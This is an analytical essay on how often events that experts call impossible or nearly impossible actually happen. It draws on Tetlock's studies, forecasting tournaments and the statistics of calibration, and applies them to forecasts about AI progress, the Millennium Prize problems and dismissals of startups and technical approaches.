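The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from experts. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends, and asked them about subjects inside and outside their own fields. By 2003 he had 82,361 probability estimates, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

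David Epstein reports in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) that 15% of the events the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened. A press review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's sequel with Dan Gardner, gives the same 15% for events with "little or no chance" and adds that about 27% of the "sure things" did not happen.

To interpret the 15%, it helps to know what the experts had to fill in. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the form. Each question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election, or economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. (This probably explains why accounts of the study disagree about its size. Three estimates per question make about 27,500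 answers, and Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* counts some 28,000 predictions, while *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), by Tetlock and colleagues, counts about 29,000.)

On such a scale, an expert who thought an outcome had a 4% chance would have rounded it to 0, so a careful expert's zeros could have come true up to 5% of the time. Rounding therefore explains at most a third of the 15%, unless "nearly impossible" also covers ratings of 1, which a careful expert might use for anything from 5% to 15%. But Tetlock's experts were overconfident elsewhere on the scale too. In an interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that when the experts were 90% confident that an event would happen, it did about 70% of the time.

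With three possible outcomes, an expert who picked at random which one to call impossible would see it happen a third of the time. The outcomes that experts called impossible happened 15% of the time, less than half as often, so the experts had some ability to pick out unlikely outcomes. They lost most of the benefit through overconfidence, as measured by the Brier score, where lower is better. For events that happen 15% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.150 on average. Someone who knows nothing and says 33% scores 0.161, and a forecaster who picks out the same unlikely events but says 15% scores 0.128. Saying 0% instead of 15% therefore gives up about two thirds of the improvement over the uninformed forecast.

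This fits the book's most famous result, that the experts barely beat a "chimp" who gives all three outcomes equal chances. Collins points out that Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, a finding that summaries of the book usually omit. Simple rules, such as predicting that recent trends will continue, did better than the experts.

#### The missing easy questions

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock was unfair to the experts. In *Tackling Tetlock* he notes that questions were chosen partly so as not to bother experts "too often with dumb questions", and he argues that the study therefore shows overconfidence only on questions where experts have not reached a solid consensus. On Econlib (2007), he described the questions as too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. Collins illustrates the second complaint by pointing out that no question offered growth of a million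 per cent as an outcome, so the chimp, which treats all outcomes as equally likely, never lost points for giving it a one-in-three chance.

Caplan's objection matters a great deal for near-zero forecasts. Suppose experts rate 100 contested outcomes at zero and 15 of them happen. Now add 900 absurd outcomes, which the experts also rate at zero and none of which happens. The experts are as good as before, but only 1.5% of their zeros now come true. The share of "impossible" events that happen depends on how many absurd outcomes the researcher includes, and there is no correct number. The 15% is a fair estimate for outcomes that informed people were still arguing about.

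How far ahead the experts had to forecast also made a large difference in Tetlock's study. Moore and colleagues summarise his results as showing that the experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average, by more than 20 points on long-term questions within their own field, and by about 3 points on short-term questions outside it. An AI researcher who says that a rival laboratory will never matter is making a long-term forecast within their own field. Tetlock's long-term questions covered at most about five years. Tetlock and colleagues note in *Long range subjective probability* that many scholars expect predictability to fall steeply after that, as small errors add up.

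### A tournament with training and scores

Tetlock's experts had no practice, no regular scores and no reward for being accurate. The Good Judgment Project, which he later ran with Barbara Mellers and others, gave its forecasters all three. It was one of five research teams in a tournament paid for by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and it did so well that after two years the agency stopped funding the other four. The forecasters were volunteers. About a quarter had doctorates, and most spent several hours a week on the questions. They saw their Brier scores on a public ranking and could change a forecast at any time until the question closed. Their overall calibration was off by only about two points.

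Moore and colleagues found that forecasters in the tournament were less reliable when they claimed certainty than when they left a little room for doubt. In 7.8% of their 494,552 forecasts, or about 38,600, the forecasters gave one outcome a probability of 100%. These forecasts came true 84% of the time, while forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. Giving 100% to one outcome means giving 0% to all the others, and most of the questions had only two possible outcomes. So an outcome the forecaster had called impossible happened in about 16% of these cases, while events put at 5% happened only about 10% of the time. A listener who took 0% as stronger evidence than 5% that an event wouldn't happen would have been misled.

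The 38,600 forecasts cover at most 344 questions, so they are weaker evidence than 38,600 independent forecasts would be. If one surprising event caught out a thousand forecasters, it would count as a thousand errors. The 84% could easily have been several points higher or lower with a different set of questions.

The 84% is also lower because IARPA left out events that seemed to have a chance below 10% or above 90%, which it considered too easy. If the question writers were right about those chances, a forecaster with the same information who said 0% when a question opened could have been right no more than about 90% of the time. Certainty became reasonable only as news came in. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and confident forecasters were right more often later in that period. Moore and colleagues found that forecasts above 95% did especially badly early on. People usually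 dismiss ventures early too. Someone who says that a two-year-old company has no chance has almost none of the evidence that will settle the question.

#### What made forecasters better

The project assigned people at random to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several opinions, to use statistical models where possible, and to watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution. The effects, on the average gap between confidence and accuracy, were these:

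| Group | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly made people less confident, and teamwork mostly made them more accurate. Both effects lasted for the whole forecasting year. However, accuracy dropped sharply near 100% confidence in all four groups, so an hour of training did not prevent it. Tschoegl and Armstrong warn that experts who discuss a question in an unstructured group become more confident without becoming more accurate. Moore and colleagues suspect that their teams avoided this because the members were strangers who had no reason to impress or please each other. Teamwork may therefore help less in settings such as investment firms, where partners probably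 do have reason to impress or please each other.

Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise on each question had little relation to their calibration or accuracy, and people in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first. The forecasters were mostly well-read generalists, so this is weak evidence about real specialists, but it is a reason not to give extra weight to a dismissal just because the speaker claims to know the field well.

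Moore and colleagues excluded the superforecasters, a small group the project had selected for their accuracy, so the 84% applies to the tournament's ordinary participants.

Friedman also tested a brief form of training by having a random half of one group of officials spend about two minutes before the survey reading how overconfident earlier classes had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, and almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. The trained officials would still have done better by answering 50% to every question.

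The rates at the extreme ends of the scale, for all the studies so far, are as follows.

| Study | Who judged what | What they said | How often they were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein | Volunteers, general knowledge | Probability of 0 | 20–30% |
| Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein | Volunteers, general knowledge | Odds of a million to one or more | 10% |
| Friedman | Security officials, mostly current facts | 0% or 100% | More than 25% |
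| Friedman | Security officials, mostly current facts | "Remote chance" | 12% |
| Tetlock | Political and economic experts, one to five years ahead | Impossible or nearly so | About 15% |
| Moore and colleagues | Tournament volunteers, usually less than a year ahead | 100% for one outcome | 16% |

### Why people overstate their certainty

One reason people wrongly call events impossible is that they estimate the odds as if they understood the situation correctly. Collins reports that when Tetlock broke down his experts' predictions, he found that they had almost always calculated the odds as if their own view of the world were right. Suppose an analyst believes that AI companies cannot survive without their own data centres, and concludes that a certain startup has no chance. If the analyst is 90% sure of the theory, and the startup would have a 20% chance if the theory were wrong, then its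 chance is 10% × 20%, or 2%, rather than the analyst's 0%.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein offered a similar explanation for quiz answers. People often can't recall a fact directly and have to piece it together from other things they remember. If they don't notice this, an inference that might be wrong feels as certain as a memory.

People also learn less from mistakes than they should. Many of Tetlock's experts said that their failed forecasts had nearly come true, but almost none excused other people's failed forecasts this way. Many also remembered giving what happened a higher probability than they had, and an expert who remembers a 0% as a 20% has little reason to change. Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds after a surprise with how far Bayes' rule required, given their earlier statements. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas, moved about 59% of the required distance,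 while "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea, moved 19%. The foxes were also better calibrated.

Experts also have incentives to overstate their certainty. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that an expert who wants media attention should be strident and "claim to know more than you do". Even the tournament gave forecasters little reason to avoid 0%. Someone who believes an event has a 2% chance but forecasts 0% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0004, which nobody would notice on a ranking. Entering 0% also saves them from having to decide whether the chance is 1% or 3%.

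#### Random error

Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from random error in people's judgments rather than bias. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed that such error can make people look overconfident even when it is as likely to go one way as the other.

Suppose a forecaster considers 900 events, each with a 10% chance of happening. The forecaster's judgment is unsteady, so the forecasts are 0% for 300 events, 10% for 300 and 20% for the other 300. The average forecast is 10% and 10% of the events happen, so there is no overall bias. Yet 30 of the 300 events that the forecaster called impossible happen, and someone who looked only at these 300 would call the forecaster badly overconfident. Someone who looked only at the 20% forecasts would think the forecaster too hesitant to rule events out, since only 10% of those events happen.

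This is worse at the ends of the scale, where errors can go in only one direction. If a forecast of 0% is wrong, it must be too low, because no event has a chance below 0%.

In the example, an event that one expert gives a 0% chance has a 10% chance of happening, whether bias or noise produced the 0%. But the cause affects how much it helps to ask several experts and average their answers. Averaging removes most random errors, but if all the experts share the same mistaken theory, the average is as wrong as each of them. Tetlock's hedgehogs seem to have made both kinds of error. Collins reports that the average of their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors went in different directions and cancelled out.

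### When forecasts are too timid

Overconfidence is not universal, as shown by three studies of real intelligence work that Friedman summarises. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat and found that the analysts were systematically underconfident, giving probabilities closer to 50% than the outcomes justified. Nicholas Miller studied 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation from US National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found a mixture of overconfidence and underconfidence, and poor calibration overall, in 99 forecasts by US analysts.

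The Canadian result is probably the most relevant of the three to experts who give advice for a living, since it is the largest and the analysts were doing their normal work. Mandel and Barnes's analysts had more time than the officials in Friedman's survey. They also had a reason to be careful, since governments look for someone to blame when an intelligence forecast fails. Some scholars think this culture discourages analysts from taking risks. A cautious analyst who calls an event unlikely may still be overestimating its chance, and a listener who automatically raised every low number from such a person would add to the error. So it matters whether speakers face consequences for their mistakes. An analyst's superiors may remember a failed forecast for years, but people who dismiss startups on social media rarely suffer for being wrong.

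#### Sharpening an average

The average of many people's forecasts is often too close to 50%, even if the individuals are overconfident. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, describe two reasons that Baron and colleagues gave in 2014. First, when an event is almost impossible, errors can raise a forecast a lot but can barely lower it, because the scale stops at 0%. If 99 people put an event at 0.1% and one person, who misread the question, says 50%, the average is 0.6%, six times what nearly everyone thinks. The median, or middle answer, is still 0.1%, and Baron and colleagues found that medians need less correction than averages. Second, people who know they are missing information keep their forecasts closer to 50%, and each of them is missing something different. The group as a whole knows more than any member, but the average still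 reflects each person's caution.

The usual correction is called extremizing, or sharpening. It raises the odds to a power, γ:

new odds = (old odds)^γ

If γ is 2, a forecast of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, becomes 1 to 81, or 1.2%. If γ is 0.5, the correction moves forecasts toward 50%, so 1% becomes about 9%. A γ of 1 changes nothing. No value of γ changes a forecast of exactly 0%, so the method can't correct a forecast that wrongly calls an event impossible.

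How much to sharpen a group's forecast, or move it closer to 0% or 100%, depends on how different its members' evidence is. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock illustrated this with a group of advisers who all put the same event at 70%. One has satellite pictures, another has a human source and a third has broken a code. If the event looked like an even chance beforehand and the three pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule says to multiply the three advisers' odds of 7 to 3 together, which gives about 93%. If all three had looked at the same satellite picture, the answer would still be 70%.

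Experts who dismiss the same company are probably more like the second group, because they have read the same news and usually give the same reason, such as a big competitor having more money. Ten such dismissals are little more evidence than one, so sharpening them would turn a shared assumption into near-certainty.

The evidence on how much to sharpen is also mixed. Han and Budescu report that analyses of the IARPA tournament found sharpening generally improved group forecasts, but that some cases needed softening and expert groups needed less sharpening than non-experts. They also studied individual forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment by professional economists in the European Central Bank's quarterly survey. For each forecast, they calculated which γ would have given the best score once the outcome was known. The median was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for growth and 0.73 for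 unemployment. A γ below 1 softens a forecast, so a typical forecast of inflation or unemployment should have been softer, although a minority that nobody could have identified in advance should have been much sharper. Sharpening is meant for averaged forecasts from well-informed people with different information, not for a single expert's dismissal.

### Why these rates don't apply directly to ventures

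Most ventures that experts say have "no chance" cannot have a 15% chance of success, because too few ventures succeed. Suppose that 1,000 startups are trying to become one of the leading companies in their industry, ten succeed, and an expert dismisses 900. For 15% of the dismissed startups to succeed, there would have to be 135 successes. Even if the expert dismisses all ten winners, only 1.1% of the dismissed startups succeed.

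Tetlock's events and IARPA's were much more common to begin with. One of Tetlock's three outcomes had to happen, and IARPA threw out anything that looked unlikely. If a third of the events in a class happen, an event that an expert dismisses without good reason has a good chance of happening, but if only 1% happen, such a dismissal is still right 99% of the time. The studies measure how far people overstate their certainty, and how much error that causes depends on the base rate.

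The base rate also depends on which outcome the speaker dismisses. A prediction that a company "won't exist in two years" is about survival, which is far more common than dominating an industry. If half the companies in a class survive that long, predictions that a given one won't could easily be wrong at least 15% of the time.

The choice of cases affects how often dismissals prove wrong, as with Caplan's "dumb questions". An investor who turns down 1,000 proposals a year is mostly rejecting ventures that nobody would argue about, and very few of these rejections will prove wrong. Experts publicly dismiss a venture mainly when someone else takes it seriously, as people did with OpenAI and Anthropic. Those ventures are more like Tetlock's contested questions, so a larger share of these dismissals should prove wrong, though probably still well below 15% if being wrong means that the venture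 became an industry leader.

Experts also judge ventures without the conditions that produce good calibration. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude that probability judgments are often poor where experts lack relevant background data or don't find out how their forecasts turned out. Weather forecasters, who are known for their calibration, learn every day whether it rained. Someone who dismisses a laboratory may have to wait ten years to find out if they were right, and by then has probably forgotten what they said. The tournament forecasters, who were scored regularly, were nearly as accurate as weather forecasters in the last week of a question. The lack of regular scoring suggests that experts on ventures exaggerate more than the tournament forecasters did.

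Moore and colleagues remark that their forecasters had less to gain from bold claims than experts who appear in the media or sell books. A rival has more to gain than either group. None of these studies measured forecasts by people with a direct interest in the outcome, such as Musk's forecasts about OpenAI.

The general pattern probably does carry over. Across very different people and subjects, stated certainty was much less reliable than it sounded, and near the end of the scale, more extreme statements were not always more accurate. The accuracy of forecasts about AI and startup investments still has to be measured separately.

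### The rule of three

A record with no mistakes doesn't show that the chance of a mistake is zero. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that if an event has not happened in n independent cases, its true rate is probably no higher than about 3/n. "Probably" here means that a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time.

The 3 comes from a short calculation. If each dismissed venture has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that none of n ventures succeeds is (1 − p)^n. The highest believable p is the one that makes this equal to 5%:

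(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Dismissals, none wrong | Highest rate the record allows |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An investor who has dismissed 100 startups and seen them all fail can use that record alone to defend an estimate as low as 3% for a dismissed startup's chance of success, but needs other evidence to go lower. Supporting an estimate of 1% takes 300 dismissals without a success, and 0.1% takes 3,000.

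Almost nobody has made enough forecasts to show that events they call impossible happen very rarely. The average forecaster in the Good Judgment Project answered 65 questions. Someone who called an event impossible on all 65, and was always right, would have shown only that such events happen less than about 5% of the time. Tetlock's experts made about 290 estimates each, three per question, and at most two of the three could be zero. Even an expert who gave as many zeros as possible and was never wrong could have shown only that the rate was below about 1.6%.

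The rule also requires that none of the dismissed ventures succeeded. One success raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and it then takes roughly 4,700 dismissals to support a limit of 0.1%. An expert whose dismissed ventures really did succeed 0.1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 of them without a success. To have a good chance of passing, the expert would need a much lower true rate, and even at 0.02% would fail almost half the time.

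The rule also assumes that cases are independent, so 300 startups that failed in the same slump count as far fewer than 300 cases. A dismissal can't be counted until its deadline has passed.

The rule limits only what a track record can prove. A forecaster can have other good reasons for going below 3/n, such as a base rate from thousands of other companies. Someone who knows how a lottery draw works can justifiably say that a particular ticket has a one in ten million chance, even if they have never bought one. A person who gives a new laboratory a 0.1% chance of success needs a comparable source for the number, because their own past successes at spotting failures will almost never be enough to support it.

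## Near-zero forecasts about AI and other technologies

The people in those studies mostly judged politics, security or general knowledge. Dismissing an AI company also involves a forecast about technology, and there is reason to expect low forecasts to be less accurate there. Base rates come from the past, so if AI systems are improving quickly, the rate at which they did something over the last ten years may be far too low for the next three. A forecaster who relies on that rate will then put too many events near zero.

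Since 2021, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. But some of the same people overestimated other technologies, so people shouldn't automatically raise every low forecast about a new technology.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded its 169 participants for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. The participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The tournament had 172 questions, 38 of which had settled by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary by the organisers, gives the average probability that each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

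| What AI systems did | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
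| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils, and AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The superforecasters' 2.3% was slightly above the 1% that defines a near-zero forecast, but it was the closest of the eight figures to that threshold. Forecasters were asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so those who gave 2025 a very low probability misjudged how soon it would happen but could still have expected it eventually.

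The 2.3% forecast was also only narrowly wrong about the date. The 2025 systems solved five of the six problems, which was exactly enough for gold that year. With one point fewer, the forecast would have looked fine until July 2026, when several AI systems got perfect scores, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

#### How surprising were the four results together?

If the four questions were independent, the probability of all four outcomes would be the product of the separate probabilities. For the superforecasters:

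0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.000031, or about 1 in 32,000

The same multiplication for the domain experts gives 0.0020, or about 1 in 500. These figures make the superforecasters' view of AI look very poor, and the experts' view doesn't look good either.

But the questions were not independent. A better way of training language models raises scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reading at the same time. Suppose the superforecasters thought there was a 10% chance of very fast progress, and that in that case the four outcomes had probabilities of 70%, 60%, 80% and 20%. Suppose that with slower progress the probabilities were about 2.6%, 1.3%, 13.4% and 0.3%. Averaging over the two cases gives back the superforecasters' column in the table. The chance of all four outcomes is then almost entirely the chance of fast progress multiplied by the chance of all four given fast progress:

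0.10 × (0.70 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.0067, or about 1 in 150

So the same four forecasts are compatible with a joint probability 200 times higher than their product. The joint probability can't exceed 2.3%, or 1 in 43, because four things can't all happen more often than the least likely of them does. For the experts, the limit is 8.6%, or 1 in 12. The real figures lie somewhere between the products and these limits, but the separate forecasts don't show where.

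If the questions were independent, the results would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The Olympiad result alone gives a ratio of only 3.7. Someone who started out undecided between the two groups' views of AI should now lean towards the experts, but probably by much less than 65 to 1, because the questions are correlated.

Across all the settled questions, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts forecasting within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

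One near-zero forecast about AI from the tournament is still open. It concerns whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his writing on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters estimated a 1% chance, and domain experts estimated 9%.

### When forecasters expected too much

On the tournament's climate questions, by contrast, forecasters expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, which was 60 times too high. Anyone who said in 2022 that these technologies had no chance of arriving on schedule was right,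 and the experts, who knew the most about them, were further off than the superforecasters.

Two simple rules also did well, and individual forecasters failed to beat either. One rule predicted no change and the other extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which then didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule is weak, and they did not beat the trend rule.

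Low forecasts were often correct in a tournament that people now remember mainly for its mistakes about AI. The success of the trend rule suggests when to distrust them, because a trend line doesn't depend on how exciting or silly a technology sounds. A low forecast deserves more suspicion if the technology has been improving quickly by a measure both sides accept, and less if supporters are counting on an improvement that hasn't started.

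Near-zero forecasts about AI can be right too. Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) asked whether this would happen before July 2025. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. The 87 forecasters put the chance at 0.1%, and the question settled as "No". An AI system solved one about fourteen months after the deadline. That doesn't make the 0.1% wrong, but anyone who remembered the forecast without its deadline, as "AI has no chance of solving one", would have been misled.

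### Did forecasters learn?

Forecasters had plenty of warnings that they might underestimate AI progress. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), professional forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in a 2021 contest run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, and underestimated progress again in his follow-up contest for 2023. The 2022 tournament is a third case, but it isn't entirely separate evidence because it partly covers the same tests.

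Forecasts for 2025 were better, although the clear errors were again on the low side. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on several tests. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60%, and Epoch AI later corrected the result to 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

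Some forecasters have overestimated the speed of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI rapidly taking over its own development. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities in their scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The scenario was still one of the more accurate forecasts of the period, because most others underestimated the pace by much more.

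#### The expert panel

The best recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They answer monthly surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public, and explain their forecasts in writing. For most questions about quantities, each forecaster gives a middle value, which they think the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

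In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*.

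However, a reader commented under the article that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score meant five correct answers, and each problem was worth almost seven points. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The small test is a good reason not to read too much into one score, but the forecast was still too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best result at 53% by the end of 2025.

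The result is clearer for FrontierMath, where the median expert on the panel expected AI to score 75% by 2030. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. Todd reports that AI had scored 94% by September 2026.

The panel has raised its forecasts, though not by much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The survey also repeated a 2025 question about how much AI would change society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8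 a "technology of the century". The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

Todd attributes the misses to a speed-up in AI progress in 2024 that forecasters weren't sure would last. Many, including Todd, forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. If that is right, the misses on programming, mathematics and task length have one main cause and count as one or two surprises rather than a dozen. Todd's ranking is also limited evidence, because it covers only 18 months in which progress was fast. Superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic in that period, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. In a slow period, the heads of AI companies would probably rank last.

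### AI and the Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the probability that AI would solve another or "substantially assist" in solving it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median expert forecast of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

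Few of the experts gave forecasts near zero. At least three quarters of them gave 10% or more for 2030, and a quarter gave 50% or more. The median was 20%, for a solution that owed a lot to AI. The historical rate of one solution in 25 years would alone justify a similar forecast, since it implies about a 19% chance of another by the end of 2030, though that figure covers solutions from any source.

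Others were much more dismissive. Todd reports that a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for this kind of achievement. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the coming progress in mathematics, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said that AI was very far from being able to say "anything serious" about the problems.

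In their written reasons, optimists on the panel cited AI's Olympiad results and a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. They expected gradual improvements to language models to be enough, especially when combined with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Pessimists replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while these problems can take whole careers. Several said that the current kind of AI could not solve them at all and that "entirely new architectures" would be needed.

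On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a proof by an internal AI system that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The paper came with a version of the proof checked in Lean. A week earlier the company had set the system to work on all six open Millennium Prize Problems. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is perhaps the best-known problem of all.

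Two of the six problems were solved within 15 months of the survey. The panel's median forecasts look poor but not absurd, since events with a 10% chance do happen. The claim that this kind of AI could not do such work has turned out to be false.

#### Has the question settled?

The panel's question may still settle as "No" for 2027. Under the criteria Murphy and colleagues give, a "Yes" requires the Clay Institute to credibly report that AI, or people who testify to substantial help from AI, have found a solution. Help counts as substantial only if most of five specialists agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and probably could not have been made without AI.

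Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, applied the Clay Institute's rules strictly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that they require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so anyone aiming to qualify by the end of 2027 had to publish by the end of 2025. He therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030, twice the median expert's figure, and 80% for 2040.

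On Mayland's reading, the 2% forecast holds up even though AI has solved the problem, because the two-year wait for the Navier–Stokes proof can't end before September 2028. The award might miss even the 2030 deadline. For the one problem solved earlier, the award came more than seven years after the solution, and the same delay now would last until 2033.

A looser reading would ask only whether the Clay Institute has reported that AI found a solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement that a Riemann proof "had been found and formally verified" a moment of enormous historic significance. It also says the "required state of rigorous human understanding" is still a long way off and defends the slow pace of the institute's evaluations. Acceptance may take time because, according to the Association for Human Mathematics'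 *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no person can yet claim to understand the proof. This objection concerns human understanding, as a computer has already checked the logic.

A near-zero forecast can therefore be correct because of its exact terms. Mayland's 2% was a good guide to what the Clay Institute would do, but anyone who took it to mean that AI wouldn't be doing mathematics at this level by 2027 was wrong within a year, and should have doubted that reading given Mayland's own 40% forecast for 2030.

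### Dismissing an approach

The pessimists on the panel dismissed an entire approach, language models, rather than a single company. Such dismissals usually rest on a technical argument, which can be correct even when the conclusion is too broad.

#### Rutherford and atomic energy

On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". His reasoning was sound for the methods he knew. Physicists broke up nuclei by firing particles at them, but nearly all the particles missed, so the beam used far more energy than the few hits released.

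Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a newspaper report of the speech. By his own account, it irritated him enough that he looked for a way round the problem, and he soon thought of one. If a neutron broke up a nucleus and the nucleus released two neutrons, those could break up two more nuclei, and the reaction would continue without a beam. Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this. Chemists in Berlin found one, uranium, in December 1938. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, and by 1956 the Calder Hall power station was supplying electricity to the British grid.

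Rutherford's remark had no deadline, so whether he was right depends on the time frame. For a company deciding in 1933 whether to build a power station within five years, he was right. After ten years a reactor had been built, but no reactor supplied useful power. After 25 years he was plainly wrong. He had good evidence that the method he was discussing couldn't produce power, but he wrongly concluded that nothing of the kind would. That conclusion assumed that nobody would find another method, even though the neutron had been discovered in his own laboratory only the year before.

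#### LeCun and language models

Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award for his part in developing the neural networks behind modern AI. He left Meta to start his own company, AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in a physical environment. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported in July that he considered large language models a dead end. Unlike Rutherford, LeCun doesn't dismiss the goal, and he expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by another route.

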